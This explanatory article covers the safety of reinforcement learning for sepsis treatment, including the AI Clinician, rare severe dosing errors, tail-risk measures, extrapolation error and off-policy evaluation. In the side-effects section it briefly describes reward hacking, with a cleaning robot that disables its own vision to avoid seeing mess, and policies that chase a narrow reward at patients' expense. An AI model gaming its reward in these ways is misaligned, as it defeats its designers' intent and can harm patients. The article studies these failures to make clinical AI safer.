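# Safety of reinforcement learning in medical treatment: rare severe errors and the testing needed before clinical use

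## How reinforcement learning chooses treatments, and what counts as a severe error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions by working out which choices lead to the highest total score over time. Medical researchers use it to look for better ways to dose insulin, set ventilators, schedule chemotherapy and, above all, treat sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A rule learned this way can do well on average but in rare cases choose a dose that kills or seriously injures the patient.

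Suppose a woman of 58, weighing 70 kilograms, arrives in intensive care with pneumonia and septic shock, the stage of sepsis at which intravenous fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure and the patient needs vasopressors, drugs that raise it by tightening blood vessels. Over 40% of such patients die in hospital, according to Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which writes the international guidelines, recommends starting with at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours (2.1 litres for her), norepinephrine as the first vasopressor, and an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries across a heartbeat. Its guidance on what to do next is less specific. If a patient still has poor circulation after the first 30 mL per kilogram, the Campaign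 accepts either generous or sparing fluids, on low-certainty evidence. Her doctors must still decide how much fluid and vasopressor to give, repeatedly over several days. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can cut off the blood supply to the fingers or the gut.

### From a patient to a Q-function

*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, explains how the standard terms apply to a case like hers. The *state* is her condition at a given moment, written as numbers such as her age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results. An *action* is what the clinicians give her next, here a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. The *reward* is a number that marks an event as good or bad, for example 1 if she survives and 0 if she doesn't. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and learning means searching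 for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Most systems treat the illness as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state s′, written p(s′ | s, a), depends only on the present state s and the action a. For a sick person, this is at best a convenient simplification. Habli and colleagues point out that a sepsis system with no memory of earlier states could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, against usual practice. The state also includes only what is in the patient's record. Nobody can log the water a patient loses through skin and breath, so the system may recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much.

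The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total reward to expect from that point on under a given policy. The *Q-function* adds one detail. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the patient in state s gets action a now and the policy takes over afterwards:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states, r(s′) is the reward for reaching one of them, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once the program has a Q-number for every pair of state and action, it chooses the action with the highest Q-number for the patient's current state. Suppose survival earns +100, death earns −100, and there is no discount. If more fluid gives the woman a 70% chance of living, its Q-number is 70 − 30 = 40. If norepinephrine gives her a 75% chance, its Q-number is 75 − 25 = 50, and the policy picks norepinephrine. If either Q-number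 is wrong, the policy can pick the worse treatment.

### Learning without trying anything

Reinforcement learning became well known through board games and video games, where the program learns its Q-numbers by trying moves, losing many games and correcting its estimates. It can't learn this way on patients in septic shock. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, call this approach impractical in clinical medicine because exploring potentially harmful actions would expose patients to risks that no one could justify outside a formal trial. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, give a hypothetical example of such exploration, in which a pump for heparin, a drug that prevents clots, keeps learning during use and begins to give dangerously large doses because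 they bring the clotting test into range faster.

Most researchers therefore use *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of records of clinicians' past decisions and tries nothing on patients. Researchers call these clinicians' treatment habits the *behaviour policy*. A dose that the clinicians hardly ever gave to a certain kind of patient is an *unsupported action* for those patients, because the records contain too few cases to show its effect.

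Many studies take their records from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, an anonymised database from a Boston teaching hospital. *Early midazolam exposure and short-term risk of acute exacerbation of COPD* (2026), which uses the database, reports that its fourth version covers 2008 to 2019 and includes vital signs, laboratory results, drugs given and outcomes. It also reports that the requirement for patients' consent was waived. Such data are plentiful and cheaper than a trial, and most studies use nothing else to test their policies. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026 and found that 45 judged their policies on historical records alone, two used a simulated environment, and three ran a trial in people.

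### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described the best-known system of this kind, a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, a database covering 2001 to 2012, training on 80% of the admissions and using the rest to choose among candidate models. They then tested the chosen model on 79,073 admissions from 128 other intensive care units across the United States.

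They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables. There were too few patients to estimate separate Q-numbers for every combination of 48 variables, so they used a clustering algorithm to sort the blocks into 750 groups of similar blocks, which became the states. The woman with pneumonia would be in one state on arrival and perhaps in another four hours later.

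For the actions, the team divided fluid volume into five levels: none, and four ranges that each held a quarter of the doses on record. They did the same for vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations. The highest vasopressor range began at 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute and had no upper end, so in training a large dose and an enormous one counted as the same action. (The recommendation itself was the median dose of the range.)

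Next the team counted how often each state followed each pairing of state and dose, and turned the counts into probabilities. As a safety measure, they dropped any transition with fewer than five examples. The only reward came at the end of the record, +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. The discount was 0.99 per block, so a late death counted almost as much as an early one. The team then used a standard procedure named policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, computes the values, switches every state to the action with the highest Q-number, and repeats until nothing changes. They repeated the whole process for 500 different clusterings and kept the model whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound.

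To reassure critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that clinicians had made the recommended choice more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, close to a third, the system recommended a choice that clinicians had made at most 5% of the time.

The team's main claim in 2018 was that the value of the system's treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians. On the test records, the estimates were 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 to +100. Ignoring discounting, a gap of that size would mean about 14 more survivors per hundred patients, in a group where about 16 per hundred died in hospital. Other researchers soon disputed the team's evaluation method. The system recommended less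 fluid and more vasopressor than the patients had received. Under its advice, they would have spent 30% of the time on vasopressors instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones.

At the system's launch, Aldo Faisal, one of its two senior authors, credited it with the lifetime experience of eight doctors (Imperial College London, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*). IEEE Spectrum's *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* reported that the team had not tried it on real patients but hoped, if trials went well, to work toward commercial software for hospitals worldwide. In the 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept, nowhere near ready to serve as a medical device.

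*Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) reused the earlier system's five-by-five grid of doses and 90-day survival goal on records from 14 Pennsylvania hospitals. Some later work is narrower. OVISS, a reinforcement learning study from 2025, examined only when to add a further vasopressor, vasopressin. Its preferred policy added the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas clinicians had waited until 0.37, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (2026). *ABC'S of AI* (2026), a guide for clinicians, treats the result with caution because the apparent effect on deaths was larger than randomised trials of such drugs would suggest.

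### Two meanings of "side effect"

In medicine, a side effect is an unwanted effect of a drug. For example, norepinephrine can reduce circulation to the fingers, and heparin can cause bleeding. Machine-learning researchers use the term for harm that the reward does not account for, whatever its cause.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is a standard source for that usage. It describes a robot whose designer wants it to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the robot gets reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but listing everything else the robot could break may not be feasible. A designer who rewards one aspect of the world implicitly expresses indifference to the rest. Amodei and colleagues class this as a fault in the objective, one that would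 persist even with perfect learning and infinite data. They distinguish it from reward hacking, where the system gets the reward without doing the job (a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess), and from unsafe exploration, where the harm comes from trying things out.

A medical version of the vase example is easy to construct. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns that rewarding only blood-pressure targets may produce a system that causes long-term harm by giving excessive doses of vasopressors. Suppose the policy treating the woman in septic shock is rewarded only for her blood pressure, receiving 1 for every four-hour block in which her mean pressure stays at 65 or above. Suppose also that a moderate dose of norepinephrine achieves this 85% of the time and a very high dose 98% of the time. The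 very high dose has the higher Q-number, so the policy picks it. As long as her pressure holds, the reward stays the same even if her fingers are dying and her bowel is starved of blood. A larger database wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimates of 85% and 98% more precise.

Here the harm is a side effect in both senses, but some harms fit only one. If a drug causes a fatal bleed and the reward is survival, the reward counts the harm, so the bleed is a side effect only in the doctor's sense. Challen and colleagues describe the opposite case, a heparin system designed to maximise the time a patient spends within the therapeutic range. The infusion then needs such careful management that other medicines arrive late. The harm comes from that delay rather than from heparin's pharmacology, and the reward doesn't count it. Below, "adverse effect" means the drug's own unwanted effect,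 and "side effect" means any harm the reward doesn't count.

To avoid rewarding short-term gains in blood pressure, Komorowski and colleagues designed the AI Clinician to optimize 90-day survival, the outcome that matters to patients. In their 2019 reply, they argue that chasing short-term physiological targets can worsen long-term survival, and that doctors also make this mistake when they keep giving fluids to improve blood pressure and urine output. One of the trials they cite compared hydroxyethyl starch with saline for resuscitation; the Surviving Sepsis Campaign now recommends against starches, based on high-certainty evidence.

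This reward is better, but it still ignores some serious harms. A patient who leaves hospital on permanent dialysis, or after losing fingers, earns the same +100 as one who leaves well, and so does one who survives after days of needless suffering. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026), a study of steroid dosing, lists among its limitations an incomplete reward and a 24-hour decision interval that may miss transient adverse events.

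Challen and colleagues brought the 2016 categories into the literature on clinical safety. Their example of a side effect is an automatic ventilator that maintains the patient's oxygen in the short term but causes lasting lung damage. They classed this as a longer-term issue, specific to autonomous systems that keep learning in use, and called such issues "merely theoretical in medicine" at the time. That seems to understate the risk, because nothing in the blood-pressure example requires a system that acts alone or keeps learning. A policy trained once on old records and then frozen would have the same fault, and a doctor who followed its advice would pass the harm on to the patient. Gottesman's group had published a warning about such policies five days before Challen's paper appeared.

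### What makes an error severe

A *severe error* is a treatment decision that is likely to cause death or lasting injury and that a competent clinician would have avoided. A reckless dose therefore counts even if the patient recovers. Disagreeing with clinicians does not by itself make a decision a severe error, because clinicians often disagree with each other about sepsis, and a system that only copied them would be of little use. But some decisions are wrong beyond reasonable dispute. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), a later hazard test of the AI Clinician, started from decisions that are "obviously" dangerous even without a gold standard for treatment.

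Side effects are one source of severe errors. Even with a flawless reward, severe errors can occur because the Q-values can be wrong for a kind of patient who rarely appears in the records.

A patient who loses her bowel to a vasopressor overdose can't start over, as a program can after a blunder in a game, and later good decisions don't undo the harm. Human errors can be just as permanent, but a fixed policy repeats its errors, giving the same dose every time the same state comes up, in every hospital that has installed it. A tired doctor who misjudges a dose harms one patient, and the doctor on the next shift may judge differently. *Trustworthy and ethical AI-enabled cardiovascular care* (2024), a review, lists flawed algorithms among the possible causes of "patient harm on a massive scale". A flawed model has already spread widely in medicine, though it only issued warnings. The Epic Sepsis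 Model was in use in many hospitals when independent researchers found that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alarms were right, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025).

In sepsis, even an error repeated this many times may go unnoticed. If 100 hospitals each treated 500 sepsis patients a year using a policy that recommends a lethal treatment in a state reached by one patient in a thousand, the error would affect about 50 patients a year. But each hospital would see such a case only about once every two years, among frail patients whose deaths are not surprising, and a death after a bad dose would look much like a death after a good one. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) add in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* that current models can't distinguish sepsis that treatment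 might reverse from sepsis that is part of dying.

Incident reports may not help much. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating clinical decision support, points out that when a system fails to raise a warning and the clinician relies on the absence of one, there is no output to log, and the missed diagnosis is recorded as the clinician's omission.

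## Why good averages and thin data hide rare harm

A policy can lower the overall death rate and still kill patients whom ordinary care would have saved. Suppose that 20% of septic patients die under current care. A new policy cuts mortality to 18% for 99.5% of them but raises it to 90% for the other 0.5%, perhaps people with an uncommon heart condition who get far too much fluid. Overall mortality is then

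0.995 × 18% + 0.005 × 90% = 18.36%

With the policy, 18,360 of 100,000 patients die instead of 20,000, a net saving of 1,640 lives. But in a small group of 500, 450 die instead of 100. The total doesn't show these 350 extra deaths because 1,990 fewer of the other patients die.

With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, current care scores 60 and the new policy 63.28, so a program that maximises average reward will choose the new policy. That might be the right choice if a hospital had to use one or the other for everybody. But the average gives the hospital no reason to look for the small group that the new policy harms. If the hospital knew about the group, it could keep those 500 patients on current care, use the new policy for everyone else, and save another 350 lives.

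### Measuring the worst cases

Financial analysts have a standard measure for losses that an average hides. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst few per cent of outcomes. For an outcome Z where low numbers are bad, Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, defines it at level α as

CVaR(Z) = the largest value, over all β, of β + (1/α) × E[min(Z − β, 0)]

where E stands for the average. The β that gives the largest value is the cut-off below which the worst fraction α of outcomes lies. If outcomes vary smoothly, the formula is just the average of everything below the cut-off. The extra machinery is there for ties, when many patients have exactly the same outcome.

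When the reward records only survival or death, CVaR depends only on the overall death rate, whatever α is chosen. Suppose survival counts as 1 and death as 0. With α at 5%, CVaR is 0 for both policies, because more than 5% of patients die under each and the worst 5% of outcomes are therefore all deaths. Once α exceeds the mortality rate m, the worst fraction includes all the deaths and some survivors, so CVaR is 1 − m/α. At an α of 25%, current care scores 0.20 and the new policy scores higher, at 0.27, despite its lethal exception.

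A finer reward, such as one that also counted organ damage, would break the ties. Even then, as Kallus points out, the worst-off tenth of patients under one policy may be different people from the worst-off tenth under another, so comparing the two groups doesn't reveal who was harmed. If outcomes follow the same bell curve under both policies, every patient may do equally well under both, so that nobody is harmed. But it's also possible that the patients who do best under one policy do worst under the other, in which case the worst-affected tenth lose 3.5 standard deviations on average. A randomised trial would produce the same data in both cases, because each patient is treated under only one policy.

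Taking the tail over individual patients makes almost any change of treatment look disastrous, since any change alters by chance who lives and who dies. In the large group above, where mortality falls from 20% to 18%, the new policy may save 2% of patients and harm nobody, or it may save 20% and kill 18% who would otherwise have lived. If a patient's fate under one policy were independent of their fate under the other, the new policy would kill 14.4%. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) shows that under mild limits on how closely the two fates correlate, the smallest possible share of harmed patients can be above zero even when the group's average effect is positive. According to *What's the Harm?* (2022), with life-or-death outcomes the CVaR of individual effects depends only on the average effect and the share harmed. If that share is 14.4%,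 the worst-affected 5% are all people whom the new policy killed.

A more useful tail lies in between, over groups of patients or over hazards. Kallus replaces each patient's unknowable individual effect with the average effect among patients who look the same in the data. In the example, that effect is a gain of 2 percentage points in survival for 99.5% of patients and a loss of 70 points for 0.5%. The worst-affected 5% are then the whole small group plus 4.5% of patients from the large one:

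(0.5 × −70 + 4.5 × 2) / 5 = −5.2 points

The group-level measure therefore shows the harm at the same 5% level where the two policies had tied. Kallus proves that the true figure for individuals is never better than the group-level one. A bad group-level result therefore establishes that some patients are worse off, but the harmed patients may simply have been grouped with others when the result is good. If nobody recorded the heart condition, for example, everyone appears to gain 1.64 points. For harms of that kind, clinicians have to define the tail by hazard, naming in advance the combinations of patient and dose that would be lethal.

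Even a well-defined tail is hard to estimate, because fewer observations contribute to the estimate the further one goes into the tail, as Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) note in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*. Among the 17,083 admissions behind the AI Clinician, a group of 0.5% would be 85 patients and a group of 0.1% would be 17, spread over 25 possible doses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin address the shortage by fitting a mathematical curve to the large losses they have and extending it to larger ones, and they test this on a financial hedging problem with rare market crashes. It is hard to see how this would work with a reward of survival or death, because there is no outcome worse than death to extend the curve to.

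### Why scarce data attracts the learner

An estimate based on few patients can be too high or too low. These errors don't cancel out, because the learning program (the *learner*) chooses the treatment with the highest estimate.

Suppose the usual treatment for a patient state gives 80% survival, known accurately from hundreds of cases. Ten other treatments each give 60% survival, and clinicians have tried each of them on four patients. The chance that all four patients survived is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, for any one of the ten treatments, and 1 − (1 − 0.1296)¹⁰, or about 75%, for at least one of them. When this happens, the records show 100% survival for that treatment against 80% for the usual one. The learner therefore recommends, about three times out of four, a treatment that doubles the patient's risk of death from 20% to 40%.

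Adding bad treatments would make this worse, because each is another chance for a lucky run. More patients per treatment would help, but slowly. The chance that at least one bad treatment shows better than 80% survival is still about 55% with five patients per treatment, and about 15% with 20.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) found a real case of this when they rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code. They looked for states in which the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than clinicians usually gave, and picked one where the patients' measurements were nearly normal. Clinicians had most often given these patients no vasopressor and 30 mL of fluid over four hours, barely enough to keep a drip open. Of the 161 patient records with that treatment, 148 ended in survival and 13 in death. The policy instead recommended 848 mL of fluid with a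 moderate dose of vasopressor. Clinicians had given that combination only six times, and all six patients had survived.

Six survivors out of six is very weak evidence. If the aggressive treatment killed one patient in five, more than double the usual treatment's death rate, all six patients would still survive about 26% of the time. The learner did not account for this. Six examples were also enough to pass the AI Clinician's threshold of five.

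Ji and colleagues then read the notes of a patient who had been in that state. She was recovering from coronary bypass surgery. X-rays had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors were giving her drugs to remove it. The policy would have restarted large doses of fluid and vasopressor, which the team judged likely to increase the risk of fluid overload. She went home in good condition five days after surgery.

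There were other cases like hers. The team examined the 100 states in which clinicians had most rarely chosen the treatment the policy recommended. These states made up 26% of the training data. On average, each had 6.4 examples of the recommended treatment and 154.5 of the most common one. In 99 of the 100 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor. The policy recommended one in 87 of them, at a large dose in 49.

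*ICU-Sepsis*, a simulated sepsis ward that researchers use to compare learning programs, provides something close to a controlled experiment on the same effect. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built it from about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III, largely following the AI Clinician's recipe, but they required more than 20 examples of a treatment in a state instead of five. They also built a version with the old threshold of five and computed the best possible policy in each. The best policy achieved 88% survival under the stricter threshold and 96% under the looser one, in a population where 77% had actually survived.

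The patients and the medicine were the same in both versions, and the estimate for the clinicians' own policy barely changed, from 78% to 77%. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the extra eight points came from rare treatments that had turned out well by chance. To check, they randomly removed treatments from both versions 32 times and measured how the best policies performed. Results varied more in the version with the looser threshold, as expected if its best policy depended on a few lucky entries. This is good evidence for their explanation, and it suggests a simple warning sign. If a policy's estimated benefit grows when its designers admit thinner data, some of that benefit is probably luck.

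### How one wrong number spreads to earlier decisions

The AI Clinician kept a table of counts, but many later systems use a neural network, which produces a Q-number for every combination of state and treatment, including combinations that no patient experienced. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) gave the name *extrapolation error* to unrealistic values for combinations that are missing from the data.

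The error does most damage through the way Q-numbers are learned. In Q-learning, the most common method, the program goes through the records one step at a time and adjusts its estimate for the treatment that the patient received:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here η is a small number that sets how far each record moves the estimate, s′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum runs over every treatment a′ that could be given in that state. The estimate for a treatment therefore depends partly on the highest estimate for the next state, whether or not any clinician ever gave the treatment with that highest estimate.

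Suppose a patient can receive treatment X now, which leads to state B in four hours, or treatment Y, which leads to state C. On a scale from −100 to +100, state C is correctly valued at 60, which means 80% survival, and the usual treatment in state B is correctly valued at 50, which means 75%. But the network estimates a value of 90 for an enormous vasopressor dose that nobody has tried in state B, when the true value is −60. With accurate values, the policy would choose Y. Instead, X takes on the highest estimated value in state B, which is 90 (ignoring the discount), so the policy chooses X and gives the enormous dose four hours later. The patient's chance of survival is then 20%, compared with 80% under Y. This can happen even when the records for the first decision are plentiful and accurate, because the value of X depends on an estimate for a later decision.

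Fujimoto and colleagues give an exact equation with this structure for problems small enough to tabulate. The error in a Q-number is the gap between the true transition probabilities and those in the data, weighted by value, plus the discounted error in the states that follow. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes another problem with neural networks. Because their outputs change smoothly, raising the estimated value of one treatment also raises the values of similar ones, so an overestimate can keep growing.

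A program that learns by trial and error would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate. In offline learning, the program cannot try the action, so it doesn't correct the estimate. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, warns that the overestimates persist and can lead a policy to treat unknown actions as the best ones.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. In one experiment, two copies of the same program learned from exactly the same data, but only one controlled the robot while the data were collected. The other copy performed far worse in every trial. In another experiment, they gave the program a million steps from an expert robot. The program soon began to choose actions the expert never took, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

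The second result matters more for medicine. Records of skilled clinicians are not necessarily the safest data to learn from, because skilled clinicians rarely give disastrous doses, so their records contain few examples showing that such doses are disastrous. A hopping robot is very different from a patient, and researchers have since designed algorithms to counter extrapolation error, for instance by lowering the values of untried actions. But the error can arise wherever the data has gaps and the program picks the action with the highest estimated value, and hospital records have many gaps.

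Medical records are somewhat better at showing which treatments to avoid than which is best. Finding the best treatment for a patient's state requires knowing what would happen under all the others, but evidence that similar patients nearly always died after receiving a treatment may be enough to reject it. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues use this difference to search for states in which patients will die whatever treatment follows, and for treatments likely to lead there. They estimated from MIMIC-III that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced their chances of survival. The method still needs data from patients who received the harmful treatment, so it can't learn to avoid a lethal dose that clinicians have never given.

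### Practising on simulated disasters

If the records lack disasters, developers could add artificial ones. *Online Learning 2*, a post on an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, gives a mathematical version of the argument for doing so. It uses a *bandit* problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and sees how well each choice turns out. In the post, each option is a complete policy, and the learner has to find a good one that almost never causes a catastrophe.

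The sequel, *Online Learning 3*, writes the payoff of an option as

payoff = reward − (risk of catastrophe) / τ

where the reward lies between 0 and 1 and τ is the tolerance for risk. With τ at one in a thousand, a certain catastrophe costs a thousand times as much as the best possible reward. The posts have far smaller tolerances in mind.

Comparing policies by averaging their payoffs over randomly drawn simulated patients takes a very long time, because nearly all the draws are uneventful and the few that matter have a very large effect on the average. Suppose a policy gives a lethal dose in a state that one patient in a thousand reaches. A tester needs about 3,000 random patients to have a 95% chance of seeing that state even once. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the tolerated error rate.

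The remedy is to draw patients from a list that contains dangerous situations far more often than a real ward does. If one case in 20 on the list comes from the lethal state, about 60 cases give the same 95% chance of seeing at least one. The learner then gives each such case one-fiftieth of its weight, so that its estimate of risk matches what would happen on the ward. Nobody has to know exactly where the danger lies, as long as the list contains what the post calls a grain of truth, meaning that every catastrophic case appears with at least some known fraction, 1/a, of the probability it has among all catastrophes. The number of trials then depends on a, which reflects the quality of the guess, and not on how rare the catastrophe is.

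The proof also assumes that catastrophes in the practice phase do no harm, that the learner has access to the frequency of each kind of patient in real use, and that at least one option never causes a catastrophe. The post calls these requirements "very tricky to meet". The last may be the easiest to meet in medicine, because a policy that avoids every severe error is at least conceivable, even though no treatment for septic shock is free of risk. The mix of patients is harder to know, because it differs between hospitals and changes over time.

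Practice in a simulator will not reveal what a policy does to patients with an uncommon heart condition if nobody thinks to include them. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), the essay by Paul Christiano that started this line of work, proposes having a team search for situations in which a system fails and then retraining it on them. Christiano saw serious problems with the approach and did not expect it to work on its own. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also discusses its deficiencies, and instead explores ways to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a whole range of inputs. In medicine, the simulator must also show correctly that a lethal dose kills. A simulator built from patient records alone has the same gaps as the records, so this information has to come from physiology or clinicians' judgement.

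Despite these conditions, the argument strongly supports deliberately testing on dangerous cases, because the alternatives are worse. A learner that learns during use, without a practice phase, could ask an expert whenever it is unsure. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, such a learner either keeps asking at a constant rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The need for help can fade if the expert's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, but an expert may not be available. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study learners that can abstain instead, and observe that nearly all the theory of sequential decisions assumes that every error is recoverable.

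### How much the gaps in the data could matter

ICU-Sepsis is a simulator that fills gaps in its data without any such knowledge. Its current version has 713 states and 25 treatments, which makes 17,825 state-treatment pairs. Only 2,238 of them, about one in eight, have enough examples to count as supported. When a policy chooses one of the other 15,587, the simulator can apply one of two rules. Under the default *mean rule*, the unsupported treatment has the average effect of the supported treatments in the same state. Under the *terminate rule*, the patient dies immediately.

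The choice of rule can determine the result. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) calculated that a policy choosing treatments at random has a survival rate of 0.78 under the mean rule, the same as the clinicians, and 0.01 under the terminate rule.

Choudhary and colleagues made the mean rule their default because they think no program should be allowed to choose unsupported treatments. They also worried that invented deaths would distort the scores, since programs could improve a lot just by learning to avoid them. The rule is defensible for comparing learning algorithms, and they warn against drawing any medical conclusions from the simulator. But it is useless as a safety test, because a policy that orders a fatal dose gets the average result of sensible doses.

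Alif and colleagues' *bracketing theorem* concerns what one can conclude about a policy without knowing the true effects of the unsupported treatments.

1. Keep the estimated effects of all supported treatments, and treat the effects of the rest as unknown.
2. Assume that every unsupported treatment kills. No possible truth is worse than this, so the terminate rule gives a lower bound on the policy's survival rate.
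3. Assume that every unsupported treatment has the average effect of the supported ones. If in truth it is no better than that, the mean rule gives an upper bound.
4. The true survival rate then lies between the two bounds. The data cannot narrow the range, because every value inside it is consistent with the supported treatments.

The gap between the bounds is no larger than the probability that the policy gives a patient at least one unsupported treatment, so the bounds coincide if it never gives one. The calculation for four policies shows how much this varies.

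| Policy | Chance of at least one unsupported treatment | Survival if all of them kill | Survival under the mean rule | Highest survival with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.989 | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |
| Clinicians | 0.476 | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Learned policy, free to choose any treatment | 0.133 | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Learned policy, supported treatments only | 0 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |

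The lower bound in the clinicians' row is 0.416, but about 77% of the real patients survived, so the bound is far too low to serve as a forecast. Clinicians quite often give a patient an unusual treatment, usually with good reason. The terminate rule is a stress test, and a low score under it means that the data don't provide enough evidence to support the policy.

Alif and colleagues call a comparison between two policies *certified* if the lower bound of one exceeds the upper bound of the other, because the result then holds whatever values fill the gaps in the data. They compared policies from 20 learning methods this way. Among pairs where at least one policy might give an unsupported treatment, only 6.6% of comparisons were certified without any assumption. For the other 93.4%, the data alone were not enough to tell which policy was better.

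Step 3 assumes *no hidden benefit*, meaning that giving an unsupported treatment once and then continuing with the policy is actually no better than giving the supported treatments that the average represents. This holds, for example, if a rare treatment works like the usual ones except for some added risk of death. Making this assumption about the losing policy raises the share of certified comparisons from 6.6% to 46.3%.

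The assumption fails when clinicians seldom use a treatment that would help. Starting vasopressin earlier than usual might be an example, if the 2025 study that favoured it is right. Finding underused treatments is also the main reason for applying reinforcement learning to patient records, so it would be odd to assume there are none. Nobody can test the assumption on the records, because it concerns cases that are missing from them.

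Alif and colleagues therefore calculated how much hidden benefit would overturn each result, and found that very little is often enough. In the table, the learned policy restricted to supported treatments scores 0.803 and the unrestricted one at most 0.802, so the result is certified. It would lose that certification if the unrestricted policy's rare treatments raised survival by just 0.2 percentage points above the mean rule. Across all the affected pairs, allowing a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit cuts the certified share from 46.3% to 24.9%.

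They also tested the method on artificial problems where they knew the truth. On a sepsis simulator, where they gave the method the exact effects of the supported treatments, all 152,237 certified comparisons were correct, including the 41,907 that relied on the assumption. In random problems where they deliberately made unsupported treatments beneficial, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that relied on the assumption were wrong, while those certified without it were still correct.

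These certificates concern average survival, so they don't protect against a policy like the one described at the start, which had 18.36% mortality and a lethal exception. They also depend on the numbers for supported treatments being exact, but any real project must estimate those numbers from patient records. When Alif and colleagues did this with simulated hospital records, about one certified comparison in ten was wrong. With only 2,000 patients and a threshold of five examples, nearly one in four was wrong. Most of the mistakes were in comparisons between policies that used only supported treatments, so they came from small samples and not from how the gaps were filled. Statistically rigorous margins of error removed the mistakes, but at 2,000 to 10,000 patients the margins were so wide that no comparison could be certified.

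Missing information about patients caused even more errors. When the team hid from the learner which simulated patients had diabetes, but let the simulated doctors see and act on it, 43.7% of the certified comparisons were wrong.

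## What past patient records can show about an untried policy

Before using a new policy on patients, developers can use *off-policy evaluation* to estimate from old records how earlier patients would have fared under it. This is difficult because clinicians chose the treatments in those records. If the new policy would have treated a patient differently, nobody knows what would have happened to that patient.

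### Weighting the patients who match

*Importance sampling* relies on patients who got the treatment that the new policy would have chosen. Suppose the policy gives vasopressin to every patient in a certain state, and clinicians gave it to one in five. The evaluator keeps the patients who received it and counts each five times, so they also represent those who didn't. With several decisions, the calculation works as follows.

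1. For each decision, divide the probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment by the probability that clinicians give it.
2. Multiply these ratios across the patient's whole record. The product is the patient's weight, w.
3. Multiply each patient's outcome by w, add up the results and divide by the number of patients.

If the policy always gives the same treatment in the same state, a patient whose clinicians chose differently even once gets a weight of zero and doesn't contribute to the estimate. The evaluator must also estimate how likely the clinicians were to choose each treatment, usually by fitting a second model to the same records.

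Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI Clinician with a variant called *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate steadier, but they acknowledged that it also introduces a bias that shrinks only as the data grow.

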